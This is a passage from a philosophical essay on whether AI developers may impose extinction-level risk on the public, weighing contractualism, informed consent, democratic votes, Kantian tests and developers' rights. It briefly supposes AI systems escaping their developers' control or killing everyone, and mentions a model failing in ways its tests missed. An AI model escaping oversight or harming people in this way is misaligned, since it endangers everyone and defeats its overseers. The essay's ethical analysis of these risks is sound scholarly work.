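Ex ante contractualism avoids treating the programmes differently, but only by allowing A, which will kill thousands of people who never agreed to it. Rüger thinks contractualists should find this kind of result hard to accept. He imagines 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and a villain who is about to shoot. If the villain fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he fires at the other 25, which are made of thick glass, those hostages will survive but be slightly disfigured. When everyone can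 see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists would protect her. When the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in it, and if disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each does better on average if the villain shoots at that box (9.62 against 9.52). Under ex ante contractualism, a bystander should then let her die. Being unable to see who is in the box hardly seems a good enough reason to sacrifice her, and not knowing which 8,200 people A will kill seems no better a reason to allow A.

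*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. An ex ante contractualist could tell a bereaved family that the programme had been a good bet for their daughter before it killed her, but that wouldn't explain why the family should be compensated.

### The volcano

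Many people will feel that B is worse than A, because B could end humanity. A contractualist can reply that this feeling is about something other than what the developer owes to living individuals. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe each other, and the loss of humanity's future may be bad for other reasons. (Kumar and others have asked whether future people can have complaints of their own.)

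But the same problem arises even when humanity's future is not at stake. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million inhabitants of a city. The government can afford to remove the danger or to treat one dying man, but not both. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, yet under both versions of contractualism the government should treat the man. Curran admits that this is hard to accept.

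Curran's main reply is that governments should judge whole programmes of disaster protection, because a large enough programme can be expected to save lives. But if each project had a 0.05% chance of saving a city, the government would need about 2,400 independent projects for a 70% chance that at least one succeeded, and about 9,200 for a 99% chance. She also sees that a useless project could pass this test if it were added to a programme that was already justified. A developer could exploit this by bundling a dangerous model with a programme of vaccine research.

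The reply would make little difference to programme B, since extinction would become more likely than not only after about 700,000 independent projects like it. It matters much more for Häggström's 35 releases at 2% each, which together carry a 51% risk. A contractualist who judged them as one programme would have to answer each person's complaint about an expected loss of about half their remaining life.

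Another possible repair is to add serious complaints together before discounting them. The 8.2 billion possible deaths under B would then count together, but the islander's possible death would again rule out every flight, because the passengers' saved hours are too trivial to weigh against a life. Curran suspects that no theory can both protect one person from being sacrificed for many people's convenience and let governments attend to catastrophic risks.

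The volcano case is a stronger objection to the theory than to the intuition. It is reasonable to think A is worse than B in one respect, because whoever runs A knows it will kill people. But the discounted complaint against B is 21 minutes whether B threatens one islander or everyone on Earth, and a sensible view of risk should distinguish those cases. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people live under. That would give everyone under B some complaint even if no disaster happened, but the size of the disaster would make no difference if people still compared complaints one at a time.

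### The patient and the newborn

At *p* = 1%, a contractualist weighs each person's complaint against the AI project, a 1% chance of early death, against that person's best reason to want it. For a newborn with 70 years ahead of her, the risk shortens her expected life by about eight months, more than for almost anyone else. If success gave everybody an extra year, even her expected gain would exceed her expected loss, and ex ante contractualists would allow the project for the same reason that they choose the risky vaccine.

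The case is harder when the benefits don't reach everyone. Suppose the newborn lives in a village that will never get the treatments, while a woman elsewhere has cancer and will die in a year unless AI produces a cure, which would give her another 40 years. Her ex ante complaint against stopping the project outweighs the newborn's complaint against continuing only if success would be likely enough to cure her. The table shows the probability required.

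| *p* | What the newborn stakes | Lowest chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 years | 1 in 5 |
| 1% | 8 months | 1 in 56 |
| 0.01% | 2.6 days | 1 in 5,600 |
| One in a million | 37 minutes | 1 in 560,000 |

At a 1% risk, then, a 2% chance of curing one woman is enough to justify endangering the whole world. The discounted ex post approach can favour the developer even more. If success would almost certainly save at least one person who would otherwise die, the complaint against stopping is a death discounted by 1%, while the complaint against continuing is a death discounted by 99%.

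Rethink Priorities reaches a similar result in a rescue case. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, compared with half a death for helping Amy, but Rethink Priorities thinks an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy.

Frick accepts that this reasoning can go too far. He imagines a mining company that can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on lowering 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. He would rescue the trapped man. With 1,000 other miners, choosing the rescue would lead to about 20 more deaths on average, and he concedes that at some number like this the company should let the man die, because other moral principles also apply. A 1% chance of extinction means 82 million deaths on average,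 so the same concession would presumably count against the AI project. Rüger objects that a theory is no longer worth much by itself if it has to be supplemented with other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Some contractualists let lesser complaints add up if they are serious enough to be relevant to the gravest one. Curran, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, tests relevance by asking whether a person could refuse to bear the lesser burden to spare someone else the greater one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road and would run a tiny risk of being killed by crossing to help. He has to cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain one. If crossing carried a 1% chance of death, many people would let him refuse. On that judgment, everyone's complaints against the AI project add up at *p* = 1% but not at one in a million.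 The dying patients' complaints add up too, so at 1% the developer would again have to compare 82 million expected deaths with the lives it hoped to save.

The newborn has a better answer than adding up complaints. Contractualists test principles, and a principle that lets one developer impose a 1% risk of extinction for the sake of a dying patient lets others do the same, since there will always be dying patients. After 69 independent uses of the principle, extinction would be more likely than not, and the newborn's stake would grow from eight months to about 35 years. She could reasonably reject that principle in favour of one that limits the total risk, even though the patient would die. Her case is stronger still if causing a death is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. If her complaint counts ten times as much for this reason, a single project at *p* = 1% needs an 18% chance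 of curing the patient, and if it counts more than 56 times as much, even a certain cure is not enough.

These comparisons assume that everyone values risk in the same way. Scharding (2020) objects that cautious people could reasonably reject a limit that bolder people accept, and proposes using the population's average attitude to risk. An average is easier to apply, but it may leave a cautious person's individual objection unanswered.

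The comparisons also treat *p* as a probability based on what people know. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) instead discounts complaints by objective risk, the chance that really exists in the world. Much of the doubt about AI may concern facts that a model's design has already settled. If the design ensures that the model will kill everyone, the objective risk is close to 100%, even if the best-informed estimate is 1%. People would then have a very strong complaint, though nobody would know it in time.

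### Wronged but unharmed

If the developer launches at *p* = 1% and nobody dies, it may still have wronged people, and Rahul Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* (2015) helps explain how. On the contractualist account that Rowe takes from Kumar, one person wrongs another by not treating her as someone he owes a justification. The man who fired a revolver at a sleeping stranger wronged the stranger in this way, even though the chamber happened to be empty, because he acted as if he needed no justification that the stranger could accept.

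This account avoids the odd result of the harm-only view, because people whom a developer recklessly endangers have a complaint while they are still alive. It also differs from the risk-right view, on which a Sunday driver slightly infringes the rights of everyone along the road. On the contractualist account, the driver wrongs nobody if she takes proper care and could justify the trip to all of them.

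On a strict reading of the account, whether a developer wrongs someone depends partly on what the developer was thinking. Executives who never considered the farmer would wrong her even if she could not reasonably reject their project. Other executives might consider her carefully, conclude from their own estimates that *p* is tiny, and launch believing they do her no wrong. But they would profit from underestimating *p*, and she could reasonably reject a principle that let them rely on their own estimate without an independent check.

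## Whether anyone has consented

A developer could ask the farmer whether she accepts the risk, instead of guessing what she could reasonably reject. If she accepted it, she would waive her right against it. Consent often has this effect. A careful surgeon doesn't wrong a patient who agrees to heart surgery and dies during it, and a boxer can't call his opponent's punches an assault. After Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how informed consent also came to govern ordinary treatment, replacing the assumption that the doctor knows best.

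No frontier developer has asked the public to consent to the risks of its AI. In 2016 Sam Altman talked of letting people around the world elect representatives to a governance board, because an outsider would want to know why OpenAI's founders "get to decide what happens to me". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and complains that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems without ever asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what rules its chatbot should follow, but it was not asking their permission to put lives at risk.

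### Using a chatbot

Some people reply that the public has consented by using chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people do voluntarily. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* proposes a deliberately low standard for valid consent, so it is a generous test of this argument. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. She needn't understand every detail, such as how a neural network works. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't think she is permitting anyone to endanger her life, and she has no way to refuse that permission and still get the recipe. She therefore fails the first two conditions, even if she has read every warning about extinction.

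Her agreement would also be too narrow. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, points out that lending someone a car for an errand doesn't authorize every trip they might take in it. Likewise, someone who accepts today's chatbot hasn't agreed to whatever its maker builds with her subscription fees.

A developer could try to repair this by adding a clause to its terms of service, in large type, saying that users accept a 1% risk of human extinction. A user who read the clause and clicked "agree" might meet all three conditions. But if she clicked "decline", she would lose the chatbot and still face the risk. Similarly, if a factory gave free coffee to neighbours who signed a form accepting its smoke, but the smoke blew over everyone, the signatures would show only that people wanted the coffee. People who are offline would never see the clause.

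A patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, but even the people who best understand the danger from AI can't escape it by refusing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, he remained as exposed to that danger as the colleagues he left behind.

Some people can't give consent, including the roughly two billion who are under 15. Parents can consent to medical treatment for a child, but generally only if it serves the child's interests. On that basis, they could perhaps accept the AI project if it was likely enough to lengthen the child's life. Even then, about four babies are born every second, so a unanimous agreement would be out of date almost immediately.

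### A veto for everyone

Häggström presents a dilemma from a 2006 article by Hansson. If everyone affected by a project has the right to refuse, a single refusal stops it. If they can't refuse, their agreement isn't informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Among 8.2 billion people, someone would almost certainly refuse. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agreed would be about 0.03%.

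Hansson adds in the same article that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, but that they should help shape it. A farmer who could only say yes or no to superintelligence couldn't ask for a ten-year delay or guaranteed access to the treatments.

Hansson argues in his 2004 paper that if everyone could veto any risk imposed on them, one neighbour could forbid another to drive through town, the second could forbid the first to heat his house with coal, and they would end up in "a society of stalemates". This is a good argument against a veto over every risk, but a weaker one against a veto over AI. If people could veto only projects that gave each of them more than, say, a 0.01% chance of dying, nearly everything they now do would continue. Häggström fears that vetoes would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth, but earlier technologies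 such as antibiotics and steam engines did not carry a 1% chance of killing everyone.

A veto is much harder to defend when *p* is one in a million. It would let one person deny everyone else a cure for cancer to avoid a risk that British regulators consider broadly acceptable from a power station. On the threshold view, a risk this small may not infringe any right, so nobody would have to waive one. On the risk-right view, the developer would still need a justification for overriding everyone who refused.

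Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, compares the two fields and favours more procedure for technological risks but a less decisive say for each individual. By Hansson's standard, that is no longer informed consent, though it may still be a reasonable way to make a decision.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Häggström's closest comparison for AI is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, because it too could affect nearly everyone on Earth. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* considers two ways people might count as having consented without being asked.

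One way to establish consent is to infer it from risks that people already accept. The average person's risk of dying in a road accident over 60 years is about 0.9%. Since people put up with that, a developer might conclude that they would put up with a 1% risk from AI too. Wong doubts that anyone has an objective scale for judging two technologies equally risky, or that people's willingness to run a risk in one part of life carries over to another. He also warns that the method would put experts in charge, since they could infer everyone else's consent from their own data. The comparison with roads is also flawed because someone who accepts a 1% chance of dying in traffic can expect her children to outlive her, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill them as well.

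The other way is to ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Doctors give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion partly because she would presumably agree if she were awake. But a developer is in a different position, because it could ask the farmer instead of guessing her answer.

It would also have trouble guessing. Hansson points out that people don't all follow the same rule for decisions under risk, and that no one has shown how those who follow different rules would reach agreement. In Jones's model, the risk that people would accept for the same economic growth ranged from 1.9% to 35%, depending on the curvature γ, so someone who chooses γ has nearly chosen the answer. Wong adds that people disagree about what makes a life good, so they would disagree about what counts as a benefit. The man of 70 who doesn't want another thousand years would not sign a contract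 that offered them as payment. (Kantians ask instead what a person could rationally consent to, which is a different test.)

### What a vote could authorize

Häggström agrees that the medical standard of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He still thinks it unjust for companies to transform everybody's life, even successfully, without democratic consent. He calls for elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it, and says neither condition holds now.

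A majority, however large, could not waive the rights of the people it outvoted, just as two of the taxi passengers could not waive the third's. But a vote might give a government the authority to infringe those rights. Governments already set speed limits knowing that lower ones would save some lives, and a driver who obeys the limit doesn't need every pedestrian's permission.

Conscription is the hardest precedent for anyone who denies that a majority may impose a risk of death on unwilling citizens. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them conscripts, and about 2.5% died. Many people think the war entitled the government to impose that risk, but few would say that a majority may impose the same risk to make the country richer. A vote for an AI project at *p* = 1% would therefore carry more authority if the project averted a comparable danger than if it mainly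 raised incomes. A vote for a project that cured diseases would fall somewhere in between.

The losers of an ordinary election can also campaign to reverse the result. That would be impossible after an AI catastrophe, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority to approve building the AI.

Someone might prefer to weight the votes. Wong mentions group consent, which Varelius and others have discussed, but considers it controversial. One version lets people veto some collective decisions and otherwise gives each person power in proportion to her stake. For AI, the result depends heavily on how we measure the stake. At any given *p*, the woman of 25 in the earlier example risks six times as much expected life as the man of 80, which would entitle her to six votes for each of his. But he would lose nearly six times as much from a ten-year wait for a safer launch as she would gain,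 and measuring the stake that way would entitle him to nearly six votes for each of hers. Equal votes avoid this dispute but ignore differences in what people stand to lose.

A national election leaves out most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill. Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2024 with about 77 million votes, which is less than 1% of the world's population. An American law permitting the project could settle what American companies owe American citizens, but it would have no more authority over a farmer in Malawi than a Malawian law would have over Californians. Many writers on geoengineering appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Applied to AI, the principle would give everyone in the world a say, but there is no global electorate. Governments could agree to a treaty on their citizens' behalf,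 but billions of people live under governments they can't vote out.

Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer on geoengineering. Under it, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Deciding this way would address the farmer's complaint that strangers in California had decided for her. It would not settle whether the project was permissible, because the institutions must respect people's rights, and someone who thinks a 1% risk of death violates her rights would say that no institution could approve it.

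Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the need for states and their citizens to consent to solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) can be overridden. If the same is true of AI, a developer might sometimes be justified in going ahead without consent. The people it overrode would still not have consented. They would keep their rights, and the developer would owe them a justification and perhaps compensation.

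### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public has given its "strong" support. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, objects that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent. Fortune (2025) listed Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among more than 1,000 early signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000.

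Under the Statement, silence counts as refusal, as it does in medicine. The demand for scientific consensus also helps make any later agreement informed, since people can't knowingly accept a risk that experts can't describe. But the signatories don't define strong buy-in or say whose they mean. The ban would never end if everyone had to agree, but if an American majority were enough, about 96% of the world's people would have no say.

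At the same time, the Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. It found that 64% did not want superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that this figure combines the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who said that developers should do so only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. Only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 64% would be about two percentage points.

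The poll's sponsor wants a ban, and the wording of the poll may have favored that position. Respondents might have answered differently if asked whether they would accept a one-in-a-million risk for a cure for most diseases. In a survey of 2,519 American adults that same month, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed opinions about the risks and benefits of AI in general. The two results are compatible, because someone can like a translation program and oppose superintelligence. Häggström cites reports of American and British polls as evidence that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow down, but most people live outside the West.

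Polls can't establish consent. Respondents give an opinion but don't release anyone from a duty, and 2,000 people can't waive the rights of the millions they statistically represent. Expecting something also isn't the same as accepting it. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) fuller analysis of its poll, most respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, but just under two thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers proved it safe.

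Polls are much better evidence that consent is missing. If 30% of American adults say "never", roughly 80 million people in one country have refused, and even if 95% were in favour, about 13 million would not have agreed. Only consent has to be informed, so these refusals count even if, as a developer may object, many of these people know little about AI. A patient who turns down an operation because she has misunderstood it still hasn't agreed to it, and the surgeon should explain it again.

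A developer has the best chance of persuading the 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. To persuade them, the developer would have to show that *p* was very low, but on the threshold view, it would no longer need their permission if *p* were low enough.

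## Kantian tests: using people merely as means, and possible consent

A developer that has nobody's agreement might still treat people in a way they could agree to, and followers of Immanuel Kant often judge actions by this standard. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that people must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this the Formula of Humanity and draw two tests from it. The mere-means test forbids treating someone as nothing but a tool, as a con man treats a rich widow. The consent test forbids treating someone in a way she could not possibly consent to.

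### Who gets used

Most ways of using people are harmless. Diners use waiters to get food, and waiters use diners to get tips. Samuel Kerstein's *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an account he has defended elsewhere, on which one person uses another if she deliberately does something to or with him for some purpose and intends his presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a falling child doesn't use the spectator, who was only in the way. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, knowing he may also hit bystanders, doesn't use the bystanders.

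A developer that risks a catastrophe is in much the same position as the pilot. It uses its engineers and customers, who mostly agree to it. But exposing the farmer to danger does nothing for the project, which would go just as well if she were not at risk.

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Derek Parfit (2004) describes a runaway train about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it into a tunnel, where it will kill one other person. In another, he can stop it only by opening a trapdoor under a woman on a bridge, so that her falling body triggers the brakes. Most people accept diverting the train but not opening the trapdoor, and many would explain the difference by saying that the bystander uses the woman on the bridge but not the person in the tunnel. The victims of an AI catastrophe would be like the person in the tunnel, because the project to build the AI doesn't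 require their deaths.

This is awkward for Nozick, who bases his side constraints on the Kantian idea that people may not be "sacrificed or used" for others' ends without their consent. If the constraints cover only use, they don't protect people whom a developer endangers by accident. If they also cover sacrifice, Nozick has to explain how a developer sacrifices someone who will probably survive.

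Parfit thinks the mere-means test is about attitudes. He imagines a gangster who regards the man selling him coffee as he would a vending machine, and who would rob him if it were worth the trouble. The gangster has a terrible attitude, but he does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Similarly, a safe launch isn't wrong just because the executive behind it sees the public only as a source of revenue, and loving humanity wouldn't justify a reckless one. Parfit would instead allow people to harm others without their consent only if there is no other way to achieve a good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to it. A developer that could produce the same cures ten years later at a hundredth of the risk would fail the first condition by launching now, unless its aim included saving the people who would die in the meantime.

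### The public as test subjects

Sometimes a developer does need the public. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, a policy it calls "iterative deployment". If the company releases a model partly to find out how people misuse it, the company intends their participation to serve that purpose, and so uses them in Kerstein's sense. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document inclines the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that policy, the company would often learn of a danger only after the public had been exposed to it.

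Using people without their knowledge isn't always wrong. In one of Kerstein's examples, lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because he knows the way. They use him, but it seems harsh to condemn them. A developer that studies users' questions to correct its model's mistakes might be equally innocent. It is harder to excuse a developer that lets fraudsters use a new model on pensioners to see what happens.

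The difference could lie in what the developer owes people. Melissa Fahmy argues in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023) that accounts based on consent give the wrong answers in simple cases. She proposes instead that one person uses another merely as a means if the use breaches a duty owed to that person. The hikers owe the stranger no duty to stay off his path. Whether the developer wrongs the pensioners then depends on whether it has a duty not to expose them to risk. But this test will not persuade people who dispute that duty, because it already assumes an answer.

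Medical ethics offers more specific guidance. According to van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, introducing a technology that people have little experience with amounts to a social experiment. He accepts Hansson's objection to individual vetoes and adds that people can't give informed consent to risks that nobody yet understands. He therefore replaces individual consent with 16 conditions derived from codes for research on human subjects. Under these conditions, experimenters should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, contain those risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually and be able to stop. They should inform their subjects, get approval from a democratically legitimate body and let subjects influence the experiment and withdraw from it. They should also reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate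 for it.

A developer could satisfy many of these conditions with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few OpenAI staff access to a model that works on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment, but it also shows that a developer can learn a good deal before involving the public. Letting people withdraw is a harder condition to meet. Mollen's *Prototype Ethics* (2025) points out that people may not know they are part of a trial, and that someone whose employer is testing a language model can't easily avoid it.

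The AI project in the running example can't satisfy the conditions on withdrawal, reversal and compensation at any value of *p*, because no one could escape a catastrophe, undo it or compensate the victims. Van de Poel's method relies on trial and error, which requires that people survive the errors. He warns against dwelling on unlikely dangers, such as tiny robots that consume the planet, because they distract people from more pressing problems. Mollen suggests that fears about superintelligence belong in the same category. Setting the danger aside would be reasonable if *p* were one in a million, but a 1% chance of extinction is a pressing problem, so anyone who does so needs evidence that *p* is low.

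### A chance to refuse

The consent test can apply even when the developer doesn't use anyone, so it can cover accidents. The test depends on what "could not possibly consent" means. Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill think people can't consent to something if they have no chance to refuse it. Someone who hears a lie can't consent to the deception, because she doesn't know about it, and a mugger's victim will lose his money whatever he says. In a passage Parfit quotes, Korsgaard writes that possible assent requires "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings".

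The farmer may have neither knowledge of the risk nor the power to refuse it. The developer could give her the knowledge by publishing its estimate of *p*, but she would still have no power to stop the launch or avoid the risk. On this reading, the project fails the test even when *p* is one in a million, because she can't refuse the risk, however small it is.

Parfit thinks a general rule against denying people a choice is clearly false. He imagines that an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger, and that rescuers can save either the stranger's life or your leg. They may save the stranger without asking you. He adds that when an act seriously affects several people, it is impossible to let more than one of them decide what happens.

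The earthquake differs importantly from the AI project because the rescuers didn't cause it. Kerstein discusses a version of the test that reflects this difference. Under this version, a passer-by who gives heart massage to an unconscious jogger doesn't wrong him, because the passer-by didn't make the jogger unable to refuse. A developer, however, creates the danger that leaves the farmer with no choice. But a driver whose car could hit a pedestrian also creates a danger the pedestrian has no choice about, so the test must still allow some small risks if it is to permit ordinary life.

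### One nurse, two risks

Parfit instead asks whether people could *rationally* consent, meaning that they would have good enough reasons to agree if they knew the relevant facts and had the choice. It may also be rational for them to refuse. If you could save either your leg or a young stranger's life, you could rationally choose to save your leg. You could also rationally give it up, because her life matters as much as yours and death is much worse than losing a leg. She couldn't rationally agree to die so that you could keep your leg. Saving her is therefore the only option to which you could both rationally consent.

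Suppose a 35-year-old nurse has 50 years left to live, and everyone will live one year longer if the AI project succeeds. At *p* = 0.01%, she would give up less than two days of expected life to gain nearly a year, so she could rationally consent. At *p* = 10%, she would give up five years to gain about eleven months. She couldn't justify this as a sacrifice for others either, because the average person, with 40 years left, would lose about three years on balance. She has no good reason to agree at that level of risk, so the launch fails Parfit's test.

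The limit for her alone is 1/51, or about 2%, and the limit for the average person is 1/41, or about 2.4%. Between these figures, she could rationally accept a small loss because people as a whole would gain. She could even consent at 0.01% if she were the one person who would never get the treatment, since she would give up two days so that billions of people could each have another year.

At a 10% risk, a patient with a year to live would gain about ten months from the launch, so he could rationally agree to it. But he could also rationally agree to give up those months to spare everyone else a much larger loss. Not launching is therefore the option that both he and the nurse could consent to. If success gave everyone 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, the nurse could also rationally accept a 10% risk.

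Parfit later adds that people must be able to give this consent in advance and unconditionally, with no option to withdraw it. Before anaesthetics, patients could rationally agree to be held down during surgery even if they later begged the surgeon to stop. The nurse could accept a single launch with a 0.01% risk on those terms. She would have much less reason to consent unconditionally to 35 releases. At 0.01% each, their total risk would be only about 0.35%, but the early releases might reveal that the later ones were far more dangerous.

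The main objection is that Parfit's test permits too much. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) points out that a person can always rationally accept some harm to give someone else a greater benefit. Parfit thinks the woman on the bridge could rationally consent to die to save the five. Kerstein observes that the same reasoning seems to let a surgeon kill a healthy patient for his organs while the patient begs for his life. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent III* (2011) notes that, on Parfit's view, people can rationally consent to things that are morally wrong. The nurse's possible consent at 0.01% therefore doesn't show that the launch is permissible. Her inability to consent at 10% is much stronger evidence that the launch is wrong, because it then fails even a lenient test.

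### "Because others will"

Kant also had a test for the principle behind an act, which he called its maxim. People should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan fails this test, because if everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan.

It is easy to imagine a world in which every developer acts on the maxim "I will build it because others will". Each developer would be right about the others, because they would all be reasoning in the same way. If a developer's purpose is to get ahead, it would be frustrated if everyone adopted the maxim, since they can't all be ahead. But the same is true of a runner who trains harder because her rivals do, and she does nothing wrong.

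The maxim has a more serious problem if the developer can't want to live in the resulting world. If seven developers each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 52%. A person who needs to be alive to achieve her aims can't sensibly will a world with that much risk. If each developer runs a one-in-a-million risk, the total is about seven in a million, and she probably can will it.

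A developer could revise its maxim to "I will build it if others will and I am the most careful". All seven companies may believe they are the most careful, though at most one of them can be.

Parfit proposes judging acts by principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Everyone could rationally will a principle of waiting until *p* is low enough. If all developers accepted it, none could justify building by saying that others were about to. A developer will answer that its rivals don't accept the principle, which is the usual argument for building first.

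### Loans and walnuts

Critics can object that Kant designed these tests for acts with known results and that they offer little guidance about probability. The borrower in his example knows that he won't repay. But suppose an honest borrower tells the lender he thinks he has a 10% chance of going bankrupt. She can refuse or charge more interest, and if she agrees, she consents to risk her money without consenting to lose it. Kantians can likewise ask whether people could agree to the risk of a catastrophe, since hardly anyone could agree to the catastrophe itself.

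Parfit's definition of rational consent makes this harder, because he assumes that people know all the relevant facts. If walnuts would kill him, he says, he has a reason to avoid them even if he doesn't know they are deadly. As with Steuwer's objective risk, the verdict then depends on whether the machine will kill everyone, so *p* no longer matters and nobody can apply the test until it is too late.

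A better version of the test depends on what people can reasonably believe beforehand. Some of the accounts that Kerstein surveys already treat actual consent this way. On these accounts, what matters is whether the person acting could reasonably believe, given the evidence and her circumstances, that the other had agreed. Kantians can treat possible consent in the same way, so that what matters is whether the developer has good reason to believe that the nurse could rationally accept the risk. The probability of a catastrophe then matters again, as does disagreement about it. Suppose the evidence leaves open whether *p* is one in a million or 10%. If the higher figure has more than about a one-in-four chance of being correct, the overall risk exceeds 2.4%, and the developer can no longer reasonably believe that the nurse could consent.

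## Developers' rights to research, enterprise and expression

A developer might answer that it doesn't need the nurse's consent because it has rights of its own. Scientists may study what they like, owners may use their property, and programmers may publish their code. People have often relied on these freedoms against governments that called their work dangerous, and those governments have often been wrong.

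### Freedom of inquiry

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a government that silences an opinion assumes its own judgment can't be mistaken. A government that stops research because it expects no good from it makes the same assumption. Nobody knows beforehand what an experiment will find, and officials who had to approve each one would probably refuse some of the most valuable. AI researchers can add that people will never learn to control powerful systems without studying them.

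Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But Article 52 lets lawmakers limit this freedom if the limit is necessary and proportionate and either serves the general interest or protects other people's rights, which include the right to life under Article 2.

The argument for free inquiry is weaker when the research is itself the dangerous act. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1976 that science claimed its unusual freedom on the understanding that thought is separate from action, and that modern experiments often remove that separation. A virologist who is free to speculate about how a virus could become more contagious is still not allowed to test her theory on passengers in an airport. Training an AI system that could escape its developers' control resembles the airport experiment,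 though the comparison would be absurd for a small, well-contained model.

### Economic liberty

Nozick's theory offers the simplest moral argument for a right to build AI. On his view, a company that bought its chips and electricity honestly and hired its engineers by agreement may build what it likes with them. John Tomasi, in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), argues that for many people, running a business is part of deciding how to live. John Rawls, by contrast, left ownership of productive assets off his list of basic liberties.

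The law is mostly closer to Rawls's view. Article 16 of the EU Charter recognizes the freedom to conduct a business only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that authorities may restrict it in a broad range of ways. American courts have let legislatures regulate business for almost any rational purpose since the late 1930s. People who want stronger protection for AI have therefore turned to state laws.

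MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the earliest of these. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the state and its local governments may restrict the private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Legislators acknowledged in the preamble that industry leaders think some uses could seriously endanger the public. But they dropped a requirement that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure have shutdown capabilities, and required a risk management policy instead.

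Montana's Act remains in force, but similar proposals in other states have made little progress. According to LegiList's *CACR 6*, New Hampshire legislators rejected a constitutional amendment on the right to compute in January 2026. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) shows that they later sent a bill like Montana's for further study. An Ohio committee approved a version in June 2026, but as of August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia.

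Nozick himself set the main limit on this argument when he wrote that owning a knife entitles him to leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest. Montana's Act likewise covers only lawful purposes. If the state banned dangerous training, a court would have to decide whether the ban restricted a lawful purpose or made the purpose unlawful. The Act also does not change federal law.

### Code and chatbots as speech

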